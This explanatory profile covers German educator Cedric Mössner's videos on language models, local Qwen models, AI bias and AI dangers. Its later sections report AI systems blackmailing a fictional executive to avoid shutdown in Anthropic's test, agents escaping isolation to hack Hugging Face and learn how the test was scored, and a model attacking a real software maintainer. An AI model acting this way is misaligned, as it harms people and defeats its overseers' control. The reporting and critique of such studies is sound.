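# Cedric Mössner's German-language videos on language models, AGI and AI dangers

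## Cedric Mössner and his YouTube channel

Cedric Mössner is a German computer scientist who explains programming, IT security and machine learning in online videos. He has taught online since 2012, in German and mainly on YouTube, where viewers know him as The Morpheus. He became known for his programming tutorials. By 2026 he was also covering AI news, including models that run on a home graphics card and AI agents that break into other companies' computers. Many viewers of his AI videos presumably first came to learn Python or web development.

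### Education and courses

Mössner studied computer science at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in south-west Germany, focusing on cryptography, IT security and machine learning. These details come from *Cedric Mössner*, a short, undated teaching profile on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO. The profile does not mention a degree or the years he spent in Karlsruhe.

His courses are easiest to trace on Udemy, a marketplace for recorded lessons. *Cedric Mössner*, a record from 29 April 2025 on the course aggregator Comidoc, lists 37 active courses with 31,024 students and about 306 hours of material. Five more courses were no longer in the catalogue. The first course appeared in June 2017, and the newest material dates from February 2023. Students had left 3,192 reviews, averaging 4.09 out of 5. These are Comidoc's counts and may differ somewhat from Udemy's own.

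Most of the catalogue covers ordinary programming: Python, C++, Kotlin and web development. Three courses deal with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights. In one, last updated in January 2018, students build six networks with PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Mössner had added a free course on Deep Learning Studio, a tool for assembling networks graphically, by August 2019, and one on TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, by February 2021. These are the dates of the last updates, so the courses may be older. He had been teaching neural networks for almost five years, perhaps longer, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

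The security courses date back about as far and total far more hours. One 12.5-hour course covers hacking websites and web applications, and a shorter one covers attacking compiled programs and writing safer C code. Another teaches how to analyze malicious software with Ghidra, a tool the US National Security Agency released for taking finished programs apart. A course on theoretical cryptography lasts 17 hours. Mössner last updated all four in 2020. He also made a six-hour course on safe passwords for people with no technical background.

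Security also sold better than machine learning. The course on hacking websites had about 2,800 students in April 2025, more than any other paid course. The PyTorch course had 490 and the TensorFlow course 66. The Deep Learning Studio course had about 3,300 but was free, as was the only course with more students, an introduction to the web library React.

Mössner's six-hour course, in which beginners build small neural networks, shows that he could teach people to build and train a network before the subject was fashionable. It shows less about his competence with the much larger networks behind ChatGPT, because engineering a commercial chatbot is very different from building small networks. None of the 32 courses that Comidoc lists by title has language models in its name.

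### From tutorials to news

Mössner has two YouTube channels. According to an author biography on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's website, undated but online by June 2026, The Morpheus Tutorials has over 250,000 subscribers and The Morpheus has over 150,000. The biography lists them as separate channels and doesn't mention a renaming. It also doesn't say which subjects each channel covers. Adding the two figures would overstate his reach, since people can subscribe to both.

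He describes his present work most plainly on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. There, under the name The Morpheus, he says he has been explaining complicated IT simply since 2012, and he also offers "Aktuelles zu Tech, Cybersecurity und AI" (current news on tech, cybersecurity and AI). On 24 August 2026 the account had about 1,220 posts and 3,480 followers, a small fraction of his YouTube audience.

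The change of emphasis is harder to date. The newest material on Udemy is from three months after the release of ChatGPT, but that alone does not show that ChatGPT led Mössner to stop making courses and start reporting on it. Most of the listed courses were last updated in 2020 or earlier, well before ChatGPT, and he may have left the platform for other reasons. He does not seem to have given up tutorials either, because Schweitzer Online still presents him as someone who records new ones.

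His videos from the second half of 2026 fit the description on Mastodon. Several of them appear on s3nnet, a German-language site about open-source software, whose founder Christian Spaan embeds other people's videos in a series called s3ntube. On 23 August, *s3ntube · Ich habe WhatsApps Code untersucht* (Spaan, 2026) presented a video in which Mössner examines WhatsApp's code to find out, according to the description, whether the messenger could be a concrete problem for him. A video from two weeks later combines his two old subjects, security and machine learning. It covers an attack in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The video's description, as given in *s3ntube · Wie 1200 Agents HuggingFace hacken* (Spaan, 2026), calls the attack technically "extrem faszinierend" (extremely fascinating).

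Spaan chooses videos that suit his readers, who care about Linux and privacy. His selection therefore shows that Mössner makes such videos, but not what share of Mössner's output they make up.

Spaan embeds these two videos from tube.the-morpheus.de, which shares its domain with the personal website that Schweitzer Online lists for Mössner. The video site runs on PeerTube, free software that anyone can use to run a video site and connect it to others, so that viewers on one site can find and watch videos from another. Mössner's site was running by 23 August 2026, so he has an outlet that does not depend on YouTube.

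### Privacy and access to information

The usual argument for such a step appears in s3nnet's *Rundschau* of 1 September 2026, an overview of German technology channels on PeerTube. Spaan argues there that YouTube adds to the file Google keeps on each viewer. Spaan adds that people who publish on YouTube depend on a Google account they can lose overnight and have to put up with unjustified copyright complaints. Mössner may not share these reasons.

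The BTC-ECHO profile reports Mössner's views on a related topic, cryptocurrencies. He regards them as an important tool for society online, and he wants an honest tool that gives no individual any privileges. He also wants them to keep platforms such as WikiLeaks accessible, because he thinks such platforms give society insider knowledge that everyone should be able to reach. He values cryptocurrencies for anonymity, which people are "constantly losing due to increased surveillance", and hopes to teach as many people as possible about the technology.

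In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. The following year WikiLeaks began to accept Bitcoin, which no payment company can block, so this part of the argument for digital money has a real case to support it. The claim about anonymity is weaker as it stands, because Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every payment in a public ledger under an address instead of a name, and anyone who links the address to a person can see that person's payments. A student of cryptography would know this, but a profile of a few sentences leaves little room to explain it.

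These views may be old. The BTC-ECHO profile mentions his teaching on Udemy, so it is very unlikely to predate mid-2017, but it could date from any time between then and December 2025, when it was online. It is also written in the third person, and the wording may be an editor's. The WhatsApp video shows that he still cared about privacy in August 2026, but not whether he still holds the same views on cryptocurrencies.

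### Four terms for the AI videos

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. People use these models to write, answer questions and, increasingly, take actions such as running commands on a computer.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. ChatGPT users instead send their text to OpenAI's computers, which return an answer. The difference matters in practice to someone with Mössner's interest in surveillance, because text processed by a local model doesn't have to leave the user's machine.

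Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. It is separate from ability, because a very capable system can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

### What exists in writing

Few of Mössner's videos are available as text. For most, the only text available is a title and a sentence or two of description, though some also have a list of chapters with times.

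A video's title can suggest a firmer conclusion than Mössner draws. On 2 September 2026, Spaan (2026) reposted Mössner's test of an open-weight model from the Qwen family as *s3ntube · Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!* The title means "Opus 4.6 for the home graphics card!" and refers to a commercial model from Anthropic. In the description, Mössner only asks whether the Qwen model really changes how people can use AI, "oder doch noch nicht so ganz?" (or not quite yet?).

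Descriptions are better evidence because they are probably Mössner's own words. Spaan signs the posts and wishes his readers a good time with the video, but the "I" in them is a person who took WhatsApp's code apart. In s3nnet's *s3ntube · Die Monopolisierung der Forschung* (2026), a repost of 2 December, the speaker reports that he ran a proof by OpenAI on his own computer. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, and the computer finished before he had got through the abstract. He then asks whether people are turning into pets who use results they no longer understand, but the description does not include his answer.

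According to its chapter list, the same video opens with more than eight minutes on the flood of AI research, followed by about five minutes on machines that do the checking themselves and six on who checks all of it. The last chapter, "Vertrauen ohne Verstehen" (trust without understanding), begins just before the twentieth minute. The list shows which topics Mössner thought worth the time, but not whether he thinks such trust is justified.

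Spaan (2026), in *s3ntube · Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?*, posted a video about AI panic on 1 November 2026 under the name of another channel, Linux Guides. Yet the video and all its chapter links lead to Mössner's PeerTube site. This alone does not prove that the video is his, because connected PeerTube sites can show each other's videos. Spaan embedded the December video, which he labelled The Morpheus, through a site at tchncs, a provider of free server services. But he calls that site his own PeerTube site, and he would have had little reason to embed a Linux Guides video through Mössner's. The Linux Guides label is more likely a mistake, and the video is most probably Mössner's.

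Mössner also contributed to a book, *IT für Anfänger* (IT for beginners) by Pusch, Schmidt and colleagues, in which IT professionals each explain their field to newcomers. His biography at Schweitzer Online comes from the listing for this book. The sixth chapter, of roughly 45 pages, covers artificial intelligence, with about seven pages on ethics and challenges and nine on the future. The table of contents names the author of every other chapter but credits this one only to "Die Autoren" (the authors). Matching the named authors to their chapters, and assuming David Kaselow is the book's editor, leaves two contributors: Mössner and Rachel-Sarah Sircar, a developer and AI consultant. They probably wrote the chapter together. If so, its statements are evidence of what both were willing to endorse, and weaker evidence of Mössner's own views.

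## How he explains and tests language models, and what he says of programming work

No transcript of a Mössner explainer on language models has turned up, so it is unknown how he orders the material or where he simplifies it. The most specific evidence of how he covers the subject is the September 2026 video that likens Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. To judge that comparison, a reader needs some idea of what such a model calculates and what it has to keep in memory.

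### From text to the next token

Qwen 3.8 27B is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. It works on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary has about 248,000 tokens, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The model turns each token of a text into a list of 5,120 numbers and sends these lists through 64 layers of calculation. An attention layer calculates how much each earlier token matters to the current one, and mixes information from the important ones into the current token's list. In "The bird flew over the", attention can add information from "bird" and "flew" to the list for the last "the". The model uses the final list to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary.

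A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose there were only three candidate words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the words have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. The seminar slides *Large Language Models* give the bird sentence a 31 percent chance of continuing with "rooftops", 14 percent with "trees" and 0.1 percent with "guitar". These probabilities imply that the score for "rooftops" is about 0.8 higher than for "trees" and 5.7 higher than for "guitar".

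The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Before applying the formula, it divides all the scores by a number called the temperature. A low temperature favours the leading candidate. Qwen recommends 1.0 when the model reasons in writing before it answers, and 0.7 when it answers directly. At 0.7 the three words would get about 77, 18 and 4 percent. For direct answers Qwen also recommends keeping only the most likely candidates that together reach 80 percent, which would rule out the third word.

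During training, the correct answer is the next token of an existing text, so nobody has to label anything. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the correct word was the one with 67 percent, the penalty is 0.41, and if it was the one with 9 percent, the penalty is 2.41. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

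Beginners' explanations usually leave some of this out. In FAU's *Large Language Models for Dummies* (2025), a talk at the university in Erlangen, the lecturer speaks of words instead of tokens for simplicity and tells the audience so. This simplification does little harm. The lecturer also calls the model a "next word predictor", which is correct but may lead someone who knows only that phrase to expect far too little of the model. After training a model to continue texts, developers train it further, typically on examples of good answers and on tasks with a checkable result. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer describe how an average text on the internet would continue.

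### Opus 4.6 on a home graphics card?

Spaan's *Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!* contains none of Mössner's tests and no verdict. The title's comparison can still be checked against published results, because Qwen's model card includes Opus 4.6. Nine of the text tests have scores for both models, given as percentages or points out of 100.

| Test | What it measures | Qwen 3.8 27B | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
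| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Tasks on the command line | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole code repository | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard questions from many fields | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 61.7 | 53.4 |
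| QwenSWEBench | Software engineering | 79.0 | 63.8 |
| CoWorkBench | Long office tasks | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Qwen's model leads on five of the nine tests, but three of those leads are weak evidence for the title's claim. Qwen built QwenSWEBench and CoWorkBench itself. On SWE-bench Pro, it corrected faulty tasks and ran its own model on the corrected version, but copied the official score for Opus. The eight-point gap may come partly from these different conditions. Opus leads on four of the remaining six tests and loses one of the other two by only 1.5 points.

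Opus's largest lead on those six tests, 9.2 points, is on Humanity's Last Exam, which requires a lot of specialist knowledge. A plausible reason is that a model with 27 billion weights has less room to store facts. Anthropic does not publish the size of Opus, but it is almost certainly much larger.

If anything, the title understates how well Qwen's model does with images. It leads on all ten image tests that have scores for both models. It scores 84.3 to the other model's 72.7 at operating a computer from screenshots, and 65.7 to 12.6 on BabyVision, a test of basic visual reasoning. These figures also come from Qwen, and developers choose which tests to publish.

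Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, combines several tests into one index. Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B benchmarks*, a page from a company that hosts models, reports that the model scored 52 on this index at maximum reasoning effort. The much larger Qwen 3.8 Max scored 58 and placed fifth overall, according to the newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The small model is close to the leaders' scores, which is remarkable for something people can run at home, but it isn't a frontier model. Opus 4.6 wasn't one in September either, since Qwen's own model card already mentions its successor, Opus 4.7.

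### Why the model fits

A graphics card calculates quickly only with numbers in its own memory. Many home cards have 8 to 16 GB, and the largest common ones have 24 or 32 GB. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so 27 billion weights take 54 GB, which is more than any of these cards can hold. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same weights take 13.5 GB.

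Real files are somewhat larger. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each. If a block's weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, 16 evenly spaced values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2. If the same block also had a weight of 7, the values would be about ten times further apart, and 0.234 would be rounded to zero. Small blocks limit how many weights one such outlier affects. In a common format, each block of 32 weights has a 16-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to about 15.2 GB.

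The card also needs working memory for the text. For every token, an attention layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at each step. Only 16 of this model's 64 layers do this. The other 48 keep a running summary of fixed size instead. In each of the 16 layers, keys and values together take up 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, this comes to 65,536 bytes per token across all 16 layers, or about 2.1 GB for a text of 32,768 tokens. If all 64 layers stored keys and values, the same text would need 8.6 GB.

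In erdaltoprak's forum thread *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a home user called CMay reports a similar measurement of 2.5 GB of graphics memory for a text of that length. Together with the weights, that is just under 18 GB, so the model fits on an expensive home graphics card with 24 GB but not on one with 16 GB.

### What the smaller version loses

As a rule, 8-bit weights make almost no measurable difference, 4-bit weights reduce accuracy slightly, and quality falls sharply below 3 bits. The loss at 4 bits is usually worth accepting, because a model with 16-bit weights that fits in the same 13.5 GB would have fewer than seven billion of them and would usually do worse than a larger model with coarser weights. Small errors may matter more in long tasks, though, because the model builds each step on what it wrote before.

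Text length is probably the bigger restriction. Qwen ran several of the coding tests with room for 256,000 tokens. By the calculation above, keys and values for that much text take about 17 GB, more than the compressed weights. Together they fill or exceed even a 32 GB card. Users can quantise the keys and values too, but CMay, in erdaltoprak's thread, compressed the values to 4 bits and still couldn't fit 128,000 tokens. The scores in the table therefore come from a model with better weights and far more working memory than most viewers could give it.

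Speed is also a limit, because the card has to read practically all the weights to produce each token. A fast home card reads about 1,000 GB per second, so with 13.5 GB of weights it manages at most about 74 tokens per second, unless it uses tricks such as guessing several tokens at once. Qwen's model also reasons at length by default, which adds to the wait. One user, CMay, gave it a single private test question that only one other local model, Google's Gemma 4, had answered correctly. Qwen's model got it right after twelve and a half minutes, using five times as many tokens as Gemma 4.

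In his description, Mössner asks whether the model changes how people can use AI. On these numbers, it does for someone who has a graphics card with a lot of memory, wants help with short programming tasks or confidential documents, and can wait. Opus 4.6 remained the better tool for long work across a big code base, if only because Anthropic's computers have enough memory to hold the text.

### OpenAI in his descriptions

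OpenAI appears more often than any other AI company in the descriptions of Mössner's videos from late 2026. Apart from the Opus comparison, no comments by him on Anthropic or Google releases were found. The dates below are repost dates, so he may have published the videos earlier.

The description of the Hugging Face video in Spaan's *Wie 1200 Agents HuggingFace hacken*, posted on 7 September, contains only his fascination with the technical side and a question to viewers about what they think. He does not blame or defend OpenAI in it.

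s3nnet's video on theoretical computer science, *OpenAI stellt die Informatik-Forschung auf den Kopf?!* (OpenAI turns computer science research upside down), came out on 9 November. OpenAI's AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with up to three yes-or-no variables. The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, but researchers had found methods that need only roughly 1.3ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, the base of this exponential, here 1.3, can't be brought arbitrarily close to 1.

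With 1,000 variables, 1.3ⁿ is a number with 114 digits, while 1.01ⁿ is about 21,000. Many results in computer science have the form "if ETH holds, no fast method exists for this problem". Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer rule out fast methods, because ETH is false. The refutation leaves open whether P equals NP, since even 1.01ⁿ eventually outgrows any fixed power of n.

Mössner explains the background at length. According to the chapter list, he spends fifteen and a half minutes on what the hypothesis is about, eight and a half on the refutation and just over five on "Was jetzt fällt" (what falls now). In the description he mentions that he studied computer science and that anyone who did will know the work built on this assumption. He attributes the refutation to OpenAI with "OpenAI schreibt" (OpenAI writes), which is the normal way to report a company's announcement in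 German and doesn't indicate doubt. He then asks what happens when a machine can simply overturn such an assumption, and who does all the work. The last chapter addresses the second question, but his answer is not in the text.

By 2 December he had checked an OpenAI result himself, the Lean proof in s3nnet's *Die Monopolisierung der Forschung* (the monopolisation of research). Running the proof at home let him check the logic without taking OpenAI's word for it, but it can't confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one described in the abstract. Someone has to read the definitions to confirm that. His question about whether people still understand the results they use is relevant here.

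The title mentions a monopoly, which the description does not. Spaan filed the post under "Digitale Souveränität" (digital sovereignty), a category that may not reflect Mössner's argument.

He seems to like testing things on his own equipment. Examples include the Lean proof, the WhatsApp code he took apart and, judging by a chapter title in Spaan's *Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?*, a blackmail test on his graphics card. This is a good habit for someone who reports on companies' announcements, because a home test can expose an exaggerated claim about a model anyone can download, though it reveals much less about models that run only on a company's computers.

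### Programming work

No statement by Mössner was found on whether AI replaces programmers or changes their work. His November question about who does all the work comes closest, but it concerns research. He almost certainly knew of the debate, because German media for developers covered it heavily that autumn. The programmier.bar podcast's *News 40/26* (2026), from 1 October, mentioned falling numbers of entry-level jobs in its title. *Softwareentwickler warnt* (Dobler, 2026), published in the trade magazine Dr. Web on 22 November, discussed a developer's warning that AI is reducing the profession to auxiliary work.

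## How he presents AI dangers and the prospect of AGI

Mössner's fullest treatment of AI dangers is *Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?* (What is there to the AI panic?), which Spaan reposted on 1 November 2026. In the description, the speaker says his aunt is afraid of the subject, and asks how justified her fear is and how dangerous the models really are. The video is most probably Mössner's, although Spaan's post credits another channel and nobody has confirmed the attribution. Its first chapter, about a model on the speaker's graphics card, fits his other videos.

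The description and five chapter titles are all that exists of this video in writing, so his answer to the aunt is unknown.

Mössner spends almost ten minutes on blackmail and less than seven on his chapter about the end of the world. German media had also covered the end-of-the-world scenario. On 16 September, in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?*, Stoppel (2026) described for the broadcaster ntv how a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. An Anthropic employee's departure had just revived that debate. *Weltuntergang durch KI*, in the Stuttgarter Zeitung, discussed whether such scenarios distract from the real dangers.

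### "Meine Grafikkarte erpresst Kyle"

The first chapter's title means "My graphics card blackmails Kyle". Kyle is almost certainly Kyle Johnson, a fictional executive in a blackmail test that Anthropic published in June 2025. The chapter list doesn't mention the test, so this is inferred from the name and the blackmail. Anthropic released the code, so anyone can try the test on a local model.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies. In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at an invented company and is instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then reads messages revealing that the company is abandoning this goal, that someone named Kyle plans to shut Alex down and replace it at 5 p.m. that day, and that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to threaten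 him. The model can reason in writing before it sends any emails, and the researchers count the runs in which it uses the affair to try to stop the shutdown.

| Model | Blackmail in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misunderstood the scenario. In an adapted version, o3 blackmailed Kyle in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. DeepSeek-R1 is the only open-weight model in the table, and it is far too large for a home graphics card. Mössner must have used a different model, whose name isn't in the chapter list.

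The researchers also changed the story to find out what triggers the blackmail. Either a conflict over goals or a threat of replacement was enough on its own. When the story had neither, only an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro used the affair to blackmail Kyle.

Many critics call the scenario contrived. A few emails reveal a secret, a deadline and the one man who can stop the shutdown, and every harmless way out seems closed. A model trained on human stories may simply be continuing a familiar plot. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on scheming AI more broadly for relying on striking anecdotes and lacking proper controls, and compares it with the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s that were supposed to show apes learning language. The criticism about controls applies less to the Kyle test, which has a control condition.

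Anthropic concedes much of this. Lynch and colleagues write that they deliberately left the models few options, that placing the important facts so close together may have made blackmail unusually obvious, and that they knew of no such case in real use. They argue that developers should find such behavior before giving models more access and less supervision. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

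That result counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the model itself judged which runs were real, and whatever led it to think a run was real may also have made blackmail more likely. The objection does show that the 96 percent figure is not a forecast for real offices. The behavior is still a problem, because an email assistant should not blackmail people even when the emails it reads resemble fiction.

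Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked artificial, and its system card reports that some harmful behaviour returned when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion.

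### What a few runs at home establish

A language model picks its words at random, so the same emails can lead to blackmail in one run and a polite reply in the next. It is not known how many runs Mössner did. He could, for example, have done ten and got blackmail in three.

If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly three blackmails in ten runs is 120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to choose the three runs. At a true rate of 30 percent, this probability is about 27 percent, so most sets of ten runs would still show some other number. The rates compatible with the result are those at which it would not be very rare. At a true rate of 6.7 percent, three or more blackmails would occur in only one in 40 sets of ten runs, and at 65 percent, three or fewer would be about equally rare. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

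If blackmail occurred in 30 of 100 runs, the range of plausible rates would narrow to between 21 and 40 percent. Ten runs without blackmail would still be compatible with a rate of up to 31 percent.

Comparing two models this way is harder still. One might blackmail Kyle in six of ten runs and the other in three of ten. Two equally blackmail-prone models that produced nine blackmails between them would show a split at least this uneven about 37 percent of the time.

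One clear case in a home test is still enough to show that a model is capable of the behavior. The test also lets viewers see the emails and the model's reasoning, which is probably more useful to someone who is frightened than a percentage. More runs of the same script would narrow the confidence interval, but only for that script and that model. A version compressed to run on a home graphics card may also behave differently from the original.

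### Who examines the large models

Mössner's video "Wer die großen Modelle prüft" (who examines the large models) lasts a little over eight minutes. In autumn 2026, he could hardly cover this subject without mentioning METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Anyone who pays for access can send the Kyle emails to a commercial model, but outsiders normally can't switch off its safeguards, study unreleased versions or read the records of a company's internal tests. Evaluators can do these things largely because companies let them, which limits their independence.

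Evaluators are clearly needed. In *KI und Kontrollverlust*, an interview with the AI researcher Jonas Geiping for the German technology site ComputerBase, Frischholz finds it remarkable how surprised OpenAI and Anthropic seem by incidents involving their own models. But evaluators can also lose control of a test, as AISI did in July 2026.

### What has already happened

The third chapter, "Was draußen schon wirklich passiert ist" (what has really happened out there already), lasts seven and a half minutes. It probably includes the attack on Hugging Face, which Mössner had covered in September.

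The attack on Hugging Face began in July, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The title of Mössner's September video, which Spaan reposted as *Wie 1200 Agents HuggingFace hacken* (how 1,200 agents hack Hugging Face), therefore overstates the number of attackers, although he may give the correct number in the video. The alignment failure was a rather mundane one, since according to METR the agents seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

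In AISI's test the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left the model connected to the internet with its cyber safeguards off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that no harm resulted. It also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it frequently called such an attack harmful when asked separately.

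Landymore (2026), in *Grim Test Finds That AI Has No Mercy for Humans*, reported that Mythos 5 had ignored warnings about harm to people while calling its actions benign. If this refers to the same experiments, as seems likely, the findings are serious, but the full headline overstates them by saying that the AI made people suffer. A model that carries out an attack it can identify as harmful won't become safe merely by learning what harm is. The newer Claude models that AISI tested attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the doubt about the improved blackmail scores applies here too.

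Both cases partly support the chapter title, because they affected real systems outside the laboratory. In *Kann uns die KI killen?*, an article for the fact-checking site Mimikama, Wannenmacher (2026) also describes agents that attacked real systems, secretly exchanged information and tried to manipulate people. Both cases began in safety tests, where people deliberately made heavy demands on the agents. They are much better evidence of weak containment and poor alignment than of a risk to the aunt when she asks a chatbot for a recipe.

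### Doom in percent

The fourth chapter is called "Weltuntergang in Prozent" (the end of the world in percent). Researchers call this percentage p(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The text does not include Mössner's own p(doom), if he has one.

The largest survey of AI researchers on this question, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), shows how much the answer depends on the wording. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They gave different groups one of three versions of the question, each asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

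| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. No individual contradicted themselves, because each group saw a different question, but the researchers as a whole evidently had no settled number in mind. Describing a specific way things could go wrong probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

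Popular accounts distort the survey further. Openstream's *Dystopian Algorithms* repeats the slogan, based on the 2022 edition, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. The median answer to the control question was 10 percent, but only about 160 of the 738 participants answered it. The slogan also omits that the question covered disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

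Even asking for an answer in percent affects people's estimates of AI risk. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of members of the public. When people answered in percent, the median risk of extinction from AI was a few percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events for comparison, it was below one in ten million. People who are unsure tend to pick a small round number, and on a percentage scale the smallest one that comes to mind is 1.

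For this reason, p(doom) is a poor guide to how afraid someone should be. Another hundred test runs will narrow the uncertainty in a blackmail rate, but p(doom) concerns a single future that nobody can run repeatedly. The surveys do show that many people who build these systems take the possibility seriously. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of the respondents surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the probability at 10 percent or more. That is a good reason to work on the problem, even though the exact figure deserves little trust.

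### AGI and people as pets

No dated written statement by Mössner on AGI, its timing, alignment or regulation was found, so there is also no written record of him changing his mind. The last chapter of the panic video, "Wo wir gerade stehen" (where we stand right now), might contain a forecast.

Mössner comes closest to the AGI debate with his question in December about whether people are turning into "Haustiere" (pets), which appears in the description that s3nnet reposted. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak both used this comparison in 2015 for a future in which machines look after people and make the decisions. Mössner applies it to the loss of understanding, which can happen well before AGI in any field where machines produce correct work faster than people can read it.

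It also shows why the wording of the surveys matters. Humans kept as well-treated pets would not be extinct, but they would be permanently and severely disempowered. A researcher who expects this future should therefore count it as a catastrophe in all three of the survey's questions, but could answer zero under the slogan's wording.

### Bias, a danger viewers can test

Three weeks after the panic video, Mössner turned to a danger that doesn't depend on AGI. The description in s3nnet's *s3ntube · Was hat es mit dem KI-Bias wirklich auf sich?* (what is AI bias really about?), posted on 21 November, mentions a trend from August in which people typed "Ich bin allein mit einem …" (I'm alone with a …) followed by a nationality. Google's AI sometimes suggested tea and small talk and sometimes the police. Mössner asks why, and whether the AI is simply as prejudiced as the internet it learned from.

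He spends almost eleven minutes on the trend itself. In the next chapter, "Allein mit einem Mann" (alone with a man), he apparently leaves out the man's nationality. If so, he provides the comparison that the viral posts lacked, because being alone with a stranger may be enough to make a model mention the police. Later chapters cover a detail that reverses the advice, cases where money is at stake, and the question "Wer ist der Terrorist?" (who is the terrorist?).

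A single word can reverse the advice because the model turns scores into probabilities. If "tea" and "police" have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance. If the score for "police" then rises by one point, its chance goes up to 73 percent. A slight association in the training text can therefore have a large effect when the scores are close, and almost none when they are far apart.

Viral screenshots are bad evidence of how often a model gives offensive answers, because people share the shocking ones. If 10,000 people try a prompt and 2 percent get an offensive reply, 200 people have a screenshot to share. A fair test changes only the nationality in the prompt, repeats each version many times and counts all the answers.

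The last chapter, "Wo der Bias entsteht" (where the bias arises), starts just before the 36th minute, but the text doesn't include his explanation. Material from the internet is at most part of the cause. Later training on answers rated by people or other models can weaken a prejudice from the original training text or add a new one. Google's search AI also draws on web pages it finds for each question, so questions about different nationalities can lead it to different sources before it starts writing.
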